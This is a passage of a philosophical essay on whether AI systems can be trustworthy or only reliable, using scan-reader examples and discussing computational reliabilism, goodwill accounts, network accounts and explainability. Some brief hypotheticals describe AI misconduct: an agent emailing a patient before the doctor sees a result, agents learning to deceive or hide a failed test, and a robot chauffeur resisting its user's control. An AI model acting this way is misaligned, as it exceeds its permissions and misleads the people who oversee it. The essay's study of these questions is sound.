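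Kelp and Simion therefore need a sense of "ought" that is neither moral nor predictive. I think there is one, and another of Tallant's examples shows it. A householder relies on rickety windows to keep out burglars but doesn't trust them, because they may well cave in at the first shove. It is false in the predictive sense that these windows ought to keep burglars out, but it is true in the sense that windows which don't are defective. It is unclear whether this third sense should affect what anyone does.

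### Two scan readers with the same score

Suppose a hospital tests two scan readers on the same 100 tumours, 80 of common types and 20 of rare types. Each reader finds 90.

| | Common tumours found | Rare tumours found | All tumours found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A** | 80 of 80 (100%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 90 of 100 |
| **Reader B** | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 90 of 100 |

Reader B's mistakes seem worse, because any system for detecting lung cancer should catch the common types. The function-based account can explain this. Hospitals have kept such systems because they find common tumours. If earlier systems seldom found the rare types, finding those types doesn't help explain why such systems still exist, and so isn't part of their function. Reader A therefore meets all its obligations, while reader B fails to do so in one case out of eight. On this account, reader A is more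 trustworthy, although the two have the same overall score.

The verdict holds only if finding common tumours is a special part of the readers' function. If their function is just to find tumours, every miss is an equal failure and the readers rank equally.

### Measuring by tumour type

A reliabilist, who holds that reliability is what matters, can reply that the hospital was looking at the wrong number. "Finding tumours" covers at least two tasks, and the readers perform differently on both. An engineer would discover this by sorting the results by type, even without ever having thought about what scan readers ought to do.

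After sorting the results, the hospital still has to combine the two rates to decide which reader is better. If every tumour counts equally, both readers score 90%. If every *type* counts equally, reader A averages 75% and reader B 93.75%, which reverses the ranking based on the obligations. Both methods require an assumption about how much the rare tumours matter.

Obligations could supply the weights, but patients' interests seem a better source. Suppose the rare tumours are so aggressive that missing one does three times as much harm as missing a common one. Reader A's ten misses then do three times as much harm as reader B's ten. A hospital that had to choose one reader and couldn't double-check its readings should choose reader B, even if reader A is better at meeting its obligations. A defender of the function-based account might say that obligations are stronger where patients have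 more to lose, which would make reader B more trustworthy. But then the strength of the obligations just depends on the harms, and the hospital could have compared the harms directly.

Obligations are more useful as evidence about future behaviour. John's sandwiches depend on his bad judgement of quantities, and if he buys a smaller lunchbox he has no reason to warn you. Similarly, the reader's manufacturer might release an update that improves tumour detection but ruins the rib outlines, and nobody at the company would notice because nobody there tests for them. When a product is supposed to do something, its makers usually test for it, repair it and announce changes. Two systems with the same record at a task can therefore differ in how reliable they are likely to be in future. A reliabilist can accept all this, since the obligation is used here as grounds for a prediction.

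One difference is harder to turn into a prediction. Suppose an AI system that reads scans finds half of all tumours of some very faint type. If no other system does better, this is a limit of current technology. If every other copy of the same software finds nearly all of them, this copy is faulty. The detection rate is 50% either way, but the hospital should ask for a repair only in the second case. Calling the system faulty means comparing what it does with what it ought to do.

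### Computational reliabilism

The best case for reliability rests on more than a single accuracy score. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) present *computational reliabilism*, a theory that Durán and Formanek first developed for computer simulations. It starts from the idea that a belief is better justified if it comes from a reliable process. People can be justified in believing what they see without knowing how eyesight works, and a doctor might be justified in believing a scan reader's output without knowing how the reader arrived at it. Durán and Pozzi call an algorithm reliable if it consistently produces outputs of scientific value "more often than not".

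They contrast this with the more popular idea that people should justify their belief in an output by making the system transparent. In practice, this often requires a second algorithm that represents what the first one did. The second algorithm might be biased or leave out something important, and using a third to check it raises the same doubt. Researchers can continue until they reach an algorithm that people can inspect for themselves, which is impractical, or they can stop earlier, in which case they need some other reason to think the last one reliable.

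Computational reliabilism looks for such reasons in how people build, test and use a system. Durán and Pozzi sort these reasons into three groups of *reliability indicators*. The technical indicators cover how the developers collected and prepared the data, wrote the code and checked the results. For a scan reader, they include a good trial and whether that sort of trial suits the decision doctors will use the reader for.

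Indicators from scientific practice concern how the system or its data draw on established theories and findings. A scan-reading system trained on biopsy-confirmed diagnoses has more in its favour than one trained on labels of unknown origin.

The social indicators come from debate and scrutiny in the wider community, including independent tests by regulators. Durán and Pozzi's example is BenevolentAI, a drug discovery system that identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Favalli and colleagues warned of possible harms, notably more herpes infections in certain groups of patients. The BenevolentAI team agreed and became more cautious about recommending the drug for those patients. The dispute gave doctors a better justified recommendation without anyone having to look inside the system.

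Because these indicators are so varied, the reliabilist can respond to the case of the doctor whose trial report came from mixed-up files. That doctor had a lot of evidence, but nearly all of it came from one trial. Durán and Pozzi call this sort of problem the "tyranny of the few", where a handful of available indicators has too much influence on the verdict. They admit it is unclear how many indicators are enough to avoid it.

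The definition of a reliable algorithm is also too weak to guide a doctor. The reader with the mixed-up trial files was right about most new patients, but not often enough to justify cancelling biopsies, given the stakes.

Durán and Pozzi raise a further difficulty about a generally reliable system that tells one cancer patient that they are healthy. On their theory the system is still reliable, but they ask whether physicians are entitled to keep relying on it. If only the error rate matters, the answer seems to be yes, since one miss in a thousand barely changes that rate. But suppose the missed tumour was large and of the most common type. A working system almost never misses a tumour like that, so the doctor should suspect a fault and stop using the system until someone has checked it. It is natural to say that the system *should* have caught the tumour, but the reliabilist can instead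 describe the miss as an error so improbable in a working system that it is strong evidence of a fault.

### An accurate system that nobody should use

Durán and Pozzi think there is more to trustworthiness than reliability. They discuss a neural network that classifies people as criminals or non-criminals from identity photographs, using features such as the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes. Its reported accuracy is about 95%. They are willing to call the network reliable but argue that nobody can trust its outputs. A judge who imprisoned someone for the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights, however accurate the network was.

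A reliabilist might first object that the 95% accuracy was measured on sorting a collection of photographs, which is a different task from finding criminals in a population. Suppose that 100 of a town's 10,000 residents are criminals and the network classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag 95 of the criminals, but also 495 of the 9,900 other residents. Only 95 of the 590 people it flags, or about 16%, will be criminals.

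That objection is sound but incomplete. Even if the network never made a mistake, the judge would still have to decide whether this defendant committed this crime based on evidence about the crime. So a system's reliability does not settle whether anyone should use it.

The example doesn't support the function-based account, however. If the network's function is to sort faces and it sorts them well, on that account it is trustworthy at sorting faces. Kelp and Simion would presumably blame the judge's use of the network, as they blame people's use of YouTube's recommender, but a reliabilist can say the same.

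### Deriving trust from reliance

Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, begins with what people expect when they rely on an AI system and uses those expectations to work out what trust must be, rather than asking what trust adds to reliance.

Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to help decide whether an X-ray shows COVID-19. Bob's reliance is *appropriate* if he follows the system's prediction when it is correct and his own judgement when it is wrong. He overrelies if he acts on incorrect predictions, and underrelies if he uses his own judgement too often. He usually can't tell at the time whether his reliance is appropriate, because he wouldn't need the system if he knew the right answer. Researchers can measure this afterwards in cases where they know the answer.

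Now suppose Bob relies on the system appropriately but with enormous effort. He compares its documentation with the latest research, interrupts colleagues to ask for second opinions, and gets a data engineer to build him a special interface. The other lung specialists do just as well with far less checking. Ferrario suggests that they trust the system more than Bob does. On this account, trust is a measure of how efficiently someone relies on the system, not a separate relation to it.

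Two things determine how much someone trusts a system. Trust is lower the more they monitor the system, and higher the more they expect to gain from relying on it. The expected gain depends on how confident they are that the system will succeed. Bob's hospital requires him to run certain checks whatever he thinks of the system, but his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in it. Anyone who relies on something trusts it to some degree, so there is no "extra factor" to look for.

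Tallant would disagree with this last claim. A driver whose car often breaks down may set off for home in it, hoping for the best. The driver relies on the car but, according to Tallant, doesn't trust it in any sense. Ferrario could reply that the driver has so little confidence in the car that the trust is close to zero. This is reasonable, but it means that the level of trust in such cases depends mostly on confidence, because the driver, out of resignation, isn't monitoring the car at all.

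Ferrario then defines a trustworthy system as one whose capabilities give people reasons to rely on it with a high level of trust, and so with little monitoring or great confidence. Reliance is *calibrated* if it results from an accurate assessment of those capabilities. The definition doesn't mention obligations, but Ferrario denies that reliability alone makes a system trustworthy. The relevant capabilities also include safety, robustness, fairness and transparency.

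Some of these capabilities would clearly let a doctor check less. A robust reader continues to work when the hospital buys a new scanner. Fairness is harder to derive from efficient reliance. A bank might do much less monitoring with a lending system that is accurate overall, even if the system treats a small group of applicants badly. Ferrario leaves designers to decide which capabilities a system needs in a given context, guided by principles such as those of the European expert group. But then Simion and Kelp can repeat their complaint that such lists have no underlying rationale.

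Ferrario's approach is more helpful with the two scan readers, because it directs attention to how well a doctor and a reader do together. Suppose the doctor also looks at every scan. The doctor knows the common tumours well and would catch nine of the ten that reader B misses but, like most doctors, has seen few of the rare ones and would catch only two of the ten that reader A misses.

| | Reader alone | Reader and doctor |
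|---|---|---|
| **Reader A (misses rare tumours)** | 90 | 92 |
| **Reader B (misses common tumours)** | 90 | 99 |

There is little point in checking reader A, which fits the judgement that it is more trustworthy, and we can explain that judgement without mentioning obligations. But if the doctor has time to check, reader B is clearly the better choice, because it gives patients better results even though it needs more checking.

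### Choosing a system and complaining about it

A hospital can choose between the readers without considering obligations if it knows how well each one detects each type of tumour, how much harm each kind of miss causes and how long checking takes. A reliabilist and a defender of the function-based account should both recommend using reader B and having the doctor check.

Kelp and Simion's own example of trust in machines suggests that, among systems of the same kind, the more trustworthy one is the one that more reliably does what it is obliged to do. People trust their own car, they write, because it is almost new, well maintained and from a trustworthy brand, and distrust a neighbour's old car that hasn't passed a safety test in years. The two cars have the same function and so the same obligations. One is more trustworthy because it is more likely to do what cars ought to do.

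The obligations matter more to users who have less information. If the doctor has heard only that both readers find 90% of tumours, the doctor will reasonably assume that each catches the common types, as any such system should, and will look only for rare ones. With reader A, this still brings the total to 92%. With reader B, it stays at 90%, because the doctor isn't looking for the tumours that reader B misses. A system that fails at what it ought to do is especially dangerous because people have planned as if it won't. But the hospital can remove the danger by giving the doctor the results for each type.

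The choice of theory has its clearest effect after something goes wrong. If reader A misses a rare tumour that such systems have never been able to find, the hospital can regret the miss and hope for a better product. If reader B misses a common one, the hospital can complain that it didn't get what a cancer detector ought to provide, and ask the manufacturer for a repair or a refund. A low score alone isn't grounds for this complaint, just as an empty lunchbox isn't grounds for one against John. This leaves open whether anyone could have a complaint against, or feel betrayed by, the reader itself rather than its makers.

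This affects how demanding the Simple View is for users. If trustworthiness is just sufficient reliability, then on the Simple View a doctor cannot rationally trust systems that are not reliable enough for the decision at hand. If trustworthiness also requires an obligation, the doctor cannot rationally trust some excellent systems either, such as the chatbot that reads scans well. But a doctor who merely relies on the chatbot can still follow all its readings, and would then order the same biopsies as a colleague who trusts it.

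The colleague also believes that the chatbot ought to get the scans right, which is false on Simion and Kelp's account. The false belief could go unnoticed for years, until an update makes the chatbot worse at reading scans and the colleague asks the company to fix it. The company would then answer that it never sold the hospital a scan reader.

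## The view that AI can be relied on but only people can be trusted

When the chatbot got worse at reading scans, the colleague asked the company to fix it. Nobody would expect the chatbot itself to apologise. Some philosophers draw on this to argue that AI systems can be reliable or unreliable, but that only people, and perhaps the institutions people run, can be trustworthy. If they are right and the Simple View is true, a doctor can still sensibly rely on an AI scan reader but can't rationally trust it, however accurate it is and however good the doctor's evidence.

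### Goodwill, betrayal and blame

Philosophers who hold this view often start from Annette Baier's 1986 account of trust between people, in which trusting someone means relying on their goodwill towards you, or at least on their not wanting to harm you. Karen Jones adds that you expect the other person to be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. On such accounts, motives matter even when they make no difference to behaviour. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. If they know this, they can predict that he will go on behaving well. If he stops, he disappoints them but does not betray them, because they never trusted him.

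Ryan accepts that people's relations with AI can have much in common with trust. A passenger in a self-driving car can be confident that it will arrive, believe that it is competent to drive, and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But Ryan argues that trust also requires the possibility of betrayal and the right kind of motive, and that AI lacks both.

Ryan thinks a computer that won't start or a dog that tears up the sofa can disappoint its owner but can't betray anyone. Tavani imagines a harder case, involving a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair because its programming left it unable to do anything else.

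Some philosophers say trust requires goodwill, which involves caring about the person who depends on you. Ryan thinks that AI cannot care, because it feels nothing and so nothing matters to it, even if engineers program it to act as though something did. Other philosophers require a moral commitment instead. Suppose a friend asks you to keep it secret that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. You should tell the police, even though he may feel betrayed. To merit this kind of trust, you must understand what your friend expects, be free to judge whether you should do it, and be responsible for your choice. Ryan argues that AI cannot be morally responsible for what it does, so it cannot merit this kind of trust either. AI can be trusted on accounts like Coleman's, which treat trust as a calculated prediction and motives as irrelevant, but Ryan considers that mere reliance.

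Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, reach a similar conclusion without denying that AI can act. In their view, trusting someone means expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons. A trustworthy data scientist collects representative data *because* this avoids bias. An AI system might collect the same data, but it could not do so out of an appreciation of right and wrong. Its reliability gives people some reason to trust it, but knowing that it cannot recognise moral reasons always defeats that reason. Dorsch and Deroy therefore recommend telling users how reliable a system is rather than encouraging them to trust it.

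Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, report that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", although he served on the European expert group that set the seven requirements for it described earlier. They explain that, on this objection, AI is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because it has no motives, such as the wish to harm you that would make a person untrustworthy.

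This creates a puzzle for the Simple View, because if nobody can trust an AI system, there is no trust in AI that could be irrational. Ryan writes both that AI lacks the capacity to be trusted and that people who do trust it misplace their trust. These claims are consistent if people can have the attitude of trust towards something that lacks the capacity to be trusted. For example, a lonely person may expect goodwill from a chatbot that sends kind messages every evening. This expectation is the attitude Baier describes, but the chatbot has no goodwill, so the Simple View implies that the person's trust is irrational.

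### Replies from norms and ordinary speech

As Song (2023) explains in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Simion and Kelp mainly object that such accounts are too human-centred because they build goodwill, or other distinctively human features, into trustworthiness itself. Song replies that many philosophers deny that any AI is trustworthy, so ruling out trustworthy AI is not clearly a fault in a theory. Kelp and Simion suspect that those philosophers deny it only because they already accept a goodwill account, in which case their denial does not independently support one.

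Kelp and Simion say that AI systems are now much better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers, and that a good account of trustworthiness should therefore let us explain how trusting these systems can be rational. But the usefulness of such an account doesn't make it true, and Ryan can already explain how *relying* on these systems is rational.

Song's main objection is that Simion and Kelp's account implies that AI systems can betray us. Kelp and Simion reply with the jokester case, but it doesn't help them much, because Song needs only one trustworthy AI system that no jokester has slandered. If it is permissible to trust that system, it is possible to trust it, and on Song's view anything we can trust can betray us.

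Kelp and Simion's other reply is better. They suggest that being open to betrayal, as opposed to disappointment, may just mean being subject to normative expectations. An AI that reads scans ought to find tumours, so users can hold it to that standard, and in this sense it can betray them. But a lift ought to work too, and a broken lift betrays nobody. Betrayal seems to require that whoever lets you down owed you something, and the sense in which a heart or a lift ought to work doesn't imply that it owes anyone anything.

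Kelp and Simion conclude that if AI can't betray anyone after all, then trust doesn't require the possibility of betrayal. People say they trust their own cars and distrust a neighbour's old one, and a theory that makes betrayal essential implies that they are all mistaken. Kelp and Simion also mention the motto of the United States, "In God we trust". Believers trust God while thinking that a perfectly good and all-powerful being could never betray them.

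The argument about cars depends entirely on how people use the word "trust". As Zanotti and colleagues point out, everyday speech hardly distinguishes trust from reliance, and people say they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologist. Ryan can therefore say that car owners use "trust" loosely without implying that they are wrong about their cars. The motto is a better example because believers do seem to have the attitude Baier had in mind. But they also believe in God's goodwill, so the example counts against the betrayal test, not against the goodwill requirement. The appeal to norms depends less on word use. Whether a scan reader's function gives patients a claim against anyone is a substantive question, although whether to call a failure "betrayal" is largely verbal.

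Zanotti and colleagues think the debate tends to become a "clash of intuitions". Philosophers usually test a definition against agreed examples, but here they disagree about the examples as well. They dispute, for instance, whether a climber trusts a rope or only relies on it, and each side's definition fits the examples that side accepts.

### A separate notion of trust for AI

Zanotti and colleagues try to get past this by asking what people need the idea of trustworthy AI for. They answer that it brings together a system's reliability and ethical matters that an accuracy score leaves out. An algorithm that detects skin cancer can do very well in testing but worse on darker skin, because its developers trained it on too few images of dark-skinned patients. People also want to know how much weight doctors should give its output when choosing a treatment, and who is responsible when it is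 wrong.

Zanotti and colleagues propose separate notions of trust in people and trust in AI. Both start from reliability, add an ethical element, and give a vulnerable person some assurance beyond a good track record. If your colleague Jessie holds a rickety ladder while you climb it, your assurance is that Jessie is morally obliged not to let you fall on purpose, though Jessie might still get distracted. With AI, features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy provide the assurance instead. Zanotti and colleagues don't want a further notion for every device, but they think AI differs from lifts and thermostats because it makes important decisions with little human guidance, and often unpredictably.

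This answers Metzinger, since it is not nonsense to call a system trustworthy if the word means something different for AI. It less clearly answers Ryan, because Zanotti and colleagues agree that current AI has no motives, goodwill or moral obligations. Ryan could accept all their factual claims and still prefer to speak of reliable and fair AI. They reply that "reliance" leaves out the risk and vulnerability that go with trust. But relying on something can leave a person just as vulnerable, as when a climber relies on an unfamiliar rope.

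They also worry that treating ethics as part of reliability would encourage people to leave moral problems to engineers. Ryan has the opposite worry, that calling AI trustworthy would let companies blame their products. Which word makes people take more responsibility is an empirical question that no analysis of trust can settle.

The Simple View's implications depend on how trustworthiness is defined. If trustworthiness includes fairness, a doctor can't rationally trust the skin cancer algorithm to diagnose patients in general, even if few of them have dark skin and its overall accuracy is excellent. On Ryan's view, the doctor can't rationally trust it even after the developers correct the fault.

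Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, raise a further difficulty. Zanotti and colleagues' list of ethical requirements includes accountability and data protection, but it is the people who run an algorithm, rather than the algorithm itself, who protect data and account for what it does. This suggests directing trust at those people.

### Trusting the people behind the system

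Ryan recommends relying on AI and placing trust in the people and organizations responsible for it. Buyers on eBay rely on its algorithms to work but trust the company to protect them from fraud. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer can't excuse itself by saying the car acted independently. A doctor who uses AI to read scans can likewise trust its developers to have tested it honestly, and the hospital to have bought it for good reasons.

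Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users can trust AI assistants that carry out tasks for them, the developers of those assistants, or both. In each case, users should consider competence and alignment. A trustworthy assistant can do what it is supposed to do and serves the user's values and interests. Such an assistant requires developers who are able to build it and who have the motives and commitments to align it with users.

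Their examples show that a system's reliability and its developers' good intentions don't always go together. A medical assistant trained on an online forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses may give dangerous advice, even though its developers mean well. A travel assistant may work exactly as its developers intend, but they may have designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid them. A user who thinks of it as a friend with good taste in holidays has misjudged the developers' motives.

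Manzini and colleagues grant that AI "cannot truly betray human trust", because it has no motives or commitments. They still apply the word "trust" to AI because, they argue, mere reliance involves regular, predictable behaviour, and how complex AI systems will behave is uncertain. This argument is weak. The weather is uncertain too, and people who plan a picnic rely on it without trusting it. The case for considering developers separately doesn't depend on this argument, because the travel assistant's user can misjudge the company whatever we call their attitude to the software.

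Manzini and colleagues combine two of the readings of the Simple View in their account of when trust is justified. They say that what ultimately matters is whether the trusted party is trustworthy, as on the correctness reading. But users have to work with the evidence they have, so Manzini and colleagues call trust "justified" when the evidence supports it, as on the evidence reading. They want that evidence to come from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and independent oversight. All of them worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, whose parent company makes such assistants, so users have good reason to want the independent oversight.

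### Trustworthy people with reliable machines

Song proposes treating the network around an AI system as a single object of trust. This network includes the system, its designers, the companies that sell it, and legal and social institutions. Song still requires goodwill for trustworthiness, but only from the parts of the network that can have it. On this view, we can and should trust the network if the technology is reliable and the people and institutions are trustworthy.

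Kelp and Simion raise two objections. First, if people can trust networks, and trust implies the possibility of betrayal, then networks can betray people, which seems no more or less plausible than betrayal by AI. The second objection is more serious. A network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in the network has perfect goodwill and all its machines are reliable, a point familiar from discussions of systemic racism and sexism. Song's account implies that people should trust such a network, but Kelp and Simion think people should not.

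Suppose a hospital screens for lung cancer with a scan reader that is equally accurate for everyone. It offers the scans during office hours, when its staff can look after patients properly. The developers are honest, the doctors are kind, and the law treats all patients alike. But night-shift workers sleep through the appointments, so their cancers are found late. Nobody in the network means them harm, yet they would be unwise to trust it to protect them. Song could reply that trust is always trust to do something, and that night-shift workers can trust the network to read a scan correctly but not to offer everyone a fair chance of having one. This reply is good, but it means that the goodwill and reliability of the network's parts aren't enough to show what we can trust the whole network to do.

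Song and colleagues develop the network account in more detail. They divide a network into the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal institutions that deal with harm. They rank the attributes each part should have, with reliability at the top, and give each attribute a threshold that depends on the context. Let *a*ⱼ be the network's score on attribute *j*, from 0 to 1, let *τ*ⱼ be the threshold for that attribute, and let *u*ⱼ be a function that converts the score into a value. If *a*ⱼ ≥ *τ*ⱼ for every high-priority attribute, the network's trustworthiness is

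*V* = Σ *u*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ).

If any high-priority attribute falls below its threshold, the network is untrustworthy. For reliability, Song and colleagues suggest squaring the score, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces its contribution from about 0.90 to 0.81. Better scores on other attributes can make up for this only if 0.90 still meets the reliability threshold.

Song and colleagues apply this to two imaginary networks for detecting breast cancer. In one, the AI is about 95% accurate, but the developers don't tell users how to deal with errors, the doctors lack training, and no clear law covers liability. In the other, the AI is less than 70% accurate and the doctors also lack training, but the developers are open about its faults and the law is good. They judge both untrustworthy, the second more so because it fails on reliability.

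The thresholds prevent a charming company from compensating for a bad scan reader. But they don't help the night-shift workers if every part of the hospital's network meets its own threshold. To exclude that network, Song and colleagues would have to add an attribute of the whole network, such as whether different groups benefit equally.

On the network account, a doctor can rationally trust the network around a scan reader without trusting the reader itself. An excellent reader in a country with no liability law may then be worth relying on, even though its network doesn't deserve trust.

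### Who can take responsibility for an opaque system?

Trusting developers assumes that they can answer for what they have made. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that they often cannot. She focuses on science, where researchers constantly depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check. Many philosophers think this dependence requires trust and not just reliance, because scientists count on colleagues not to fake results, work carelessly or steal ideas. Such trust makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility.

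Ordinary instruments fit this view. A biologist who doesn't understand how a microscope works can trust its designers, who do, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. Koskinen thinks this kind of trust isn't possible with many AI systems, because their workings are too fast and complex for anyone, including their developers, to follow fully. Nobody can then take full, informed responsibility for choices made inside the system, some of which involve values, such as which kind of error is worse.

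Koskinen describes researchers who printed a patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. People notice that mistake at once, but a less absurd one could enter the scientific record unnoticed. Koskinen objects to treating a scientist and a classifier as a single extended agent for which the scientist is responsible. With a familiar instrument, the scientist or someone they trust can step back and explain how it works, but Koskinen argues that nobody can do this with an opaque classifier. This makes the classifier a "quasi-agent" that scientists depend on as they do on a colleague but can't hold responsible.

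Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but thinks Koskinen asks too much of them, because human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan and describe her training and track record, but she can't report everything in her brain that led to the diagnosis. If trust required that, nobody could trust any scientist. Similarly, developers can choose the training data, hide parts of an image to see whether performance drops, and retrain a system that uses the wrong features. Peters concludes that developers who do enough of this, work with scientists, and monitor the results can take responsibility for an opaque system.

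In a 2024 response that Peters quotes, Koskinen insists that researchers must be able to explain on request how they classified their data. She adds that developers may still be morally and legally responsible for releasing a tool, even if they can't take informed responsibility for its conclusions. Peters objects that this lets developers disown failings they could have prevented, and suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees.

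Peters is right that opacity alone can't be the problem. Koskinen's best point is that scientists normally defend a claim with public grounds that others can check, rather than by describing the mental process that produced it. A second radiologist, for example, can look at the plaques. If a classifier sorts ten million images, nobody can look at them all, but someone can still be responsible for deciding to rely on the classifier, as a hospital is responsible for hiring a surgeon whose mind it can't inspect. Ryan's proposal requires only this kind of responsibility, whereas Koskinen requires someone who can answer for each result, and in research on that scale there may be no such person.

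### Agents that plan and act

Ryan's argument is explicitly about AI built for specific tasks, and Zanotti and colleagues set aside artificial agents with intentions and free will as conjecture. By 2026, AI agents were planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. These systems are agents in Manzini and colleagues' sense, which requires a system to pursue a user's general goal without step-by-step instructions but doesn't require it to have intentions.

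*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when such an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it got things right. The first question doesn't arise with a system that only reads scans. Suppose an agent reads a scan, correctly finds cancer and emails the patient before the doctor has seen the result. The doctor will say that the agent overstepped, which is a complaint about its respect for boundaries, not its accuracy. Tavani's excuse for the robot chauffeur also fits badly here, at least on the surface, because an agent that usually asks permission before contacting patients evidently had an alternative.

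Philosophers still disagree about whether this is the right kind of agency. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, define agents by what they do. They argue that if an agent is reliably truthful, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its views, it serves the same function as an honest person, whatever its internal states. But they write that current agents pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else, such as a reward in training. Such agents resemble Ryan's employer, who behaves well only because of the penalties. Marchal and colleagues could say his motive matters only because he would behave badly if the law changed, but someone who follows Baier will answer that his staff can't trust him even if the law stays the same.

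Song and colleagues hold that contemporary AI doesn't meet even the minimal requirements of genuine agency. They draw on the Confucian virtue of *xìn*, or trustworthiness, which involves judging whether a commitment is still right to keep. For example, a person who has promised to help a friend should refuse on learning that the friend has committed murder. A language model can produce the words of a promise, but Song and colleagues think *xìn* requires ethical understanding behind them. An AI agent might well abandon a task on discovering that it would help a murderer, but better planning wouldn't settle the dispute over whether the agent understood why it should.

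Autonomy challenges the claim that AI is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents working with other agents might learn to deceive or withhold information to reach their goals. If an agent hid a failed test from its user for this reason, "untrustworthy" would describe it better than "unreliable". It must then make sense to ask whether another agent is trustworthy. It doesn't follow that any agent is, since something could be capable of deceit but not of goodwill.

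Responsibility is the greater obstacle. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers a formal test, under which an agent acts irresponsibly if it does something it knows the norms in its knowledge base prohibit, and is not responsible if it doesn't know this. Software could pass or fail such a test without caring about anything. But developers write the norms, so an agent could never be responsible for breaking a norm its developers forgot to include, and the developers would be to blame. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls autonomous agents responsible for their own choices, but still gives their owners ultimate responsibility.

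An agent's behaviour also depends on how people set it up, so *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, including the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model. The agent could email the patient only because the hospital had given it access to email. The doctor can revoke that access, as one might with a junior colleague who had overstepped, but the hospital has to apologise to the patient.

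## The case that rational trust needs explanation

When the hospital apologises for the agent's email, the patient will probably ask why the agent sent it. Many people think it is irrational to trust a system if nobody can answer questions like this. They could have at least three different claims in mind.

One claim is that explanation is part of what trust *is*. If so, a doctor who has no idea why an AI system calls a spot on a scan cancerous can rely on the system but can't trust it. Another claim is that explanation is part of what makes a system *trustworthy*, so an unexplainable system isn't trustworthy no matter how few tumours it misses. Fan defends a claim like this against Baron, and Simion and Kelp accept it for credit scoring. A more modest claim is that explanation is *evidence* of trustworthiness. A system could then be trustworthy without being explainable, but its users would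 have no good way to tell.

If explanation is part of trustworthiness, the Simple View implies that rational trust requires explanation. If explanation is evidence of trustworthiness, a defender of the Simple View can add it as a further condition, because the view doesn't imply that trustworthiness is enough for rational trust. If explanation is part of trust, people merely rely on unexplained systems, and the Simple View doesn't apply to that reliance. The explainability view is a rival to the Simple View only if users need an explanation to trust rationally even when a system is trustworthy and they have other good evidence that it is.

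### How and why a task gets done

In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher von Eschenbach (2021) argues that before people trust anyone, they need good reason to think the other party competent. That isn't enough for trust. A regular customer has good reason to think a barista competent at making coffee, but seems merely to rely on the barista. Trust makes people vulnerable, so they also need good reason to think the other party will act on their behalf.

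Suppose you give a broker some money to invest, and she knows how much you care about climate change. She earns you a good return, but does it by investing in coal power plants. You could justifiably feel betrayed. Von Eschenbach concludes from cases like this that in moral matters, how and why someone does a task matters as much as whether they do it. So you can't judge the broker trustworthy without some insight into how she will invest and on what principles. The same applies to AI systems. Deep Patient, a network that researchers trained on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients, was unusually good at predicting future illness, but nobody could say how it reached its predictions. On this account, Deep Patient may be reliable, but trust in it isn't fitting.

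The account requires the reasons for a particular decision, not a full description of the system's workings. A patient can trust a doctor without studying pathology, but needs the doctor's reasons for the decision. A printout of the doctor's brain activity wouldn't help. So Peters's point that human minds are opaque too doesn't count against this version of the argument.

The broker example shows that you care about more than your return, but not that you need to know the broker's reasons. A list of her investments would reveal the coal plants whatever she was thinking, and ten years of quarterly lists would give you good evidence about the next one. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to predict whether offenders will reoffend, is another of von Eschenbach's examples, and it works in much the same way. Journalists at ProPublica compared its predictions with what later happened and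 found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk much more often than white ones. They didn't need an explanation of any single prediction to do this. Later analysts questioned the finding. They also raised other concerns that the tool's secrecy had hidden, and these are a better argument for transparency than the original finding.

The argument also requires only that someone in a chain of trust understand the explanation, not that every user have one. Most patients couldn't use a technical explanation, so von Eschenbach proposes that they trust the doctor, who trusts a technician, who understands it.

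A defender of the Simple View can accept that trusting well requires good reason to think a system will serve one's interests. That requirement conflicts instead with Simion and Kelp's account of trustworthiness, because they count YouTube's recommender as trustworthy at keeping people watching even though it doesn't act on the viewers' behalf.

### Explanation and monitoring

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) ask when the common claim that explainability "fosters trust" would be true. They treat trust as a belief that the system is trustworthy, combined with a willingness to rely on it without monitoring it. On their account, explanation fosters trust only if it justifies this belief and the belief then leads the user to monitor the system less. They add that the system's actual trustworthiness must cause the belief, as with warranted trust in *Formalizing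 Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

These conditions exclude some cases where people might say an explanation fostered trust. A doctor might stop checking a scan reader's results because its heatmaps look impressive, but impressive heatmaps don't justify believing that it is accurate. An explanation might give a more careful doctor good reason to believe that the scan reader is accurate, but if she still checks every result, she doesn't trust it in this sense.

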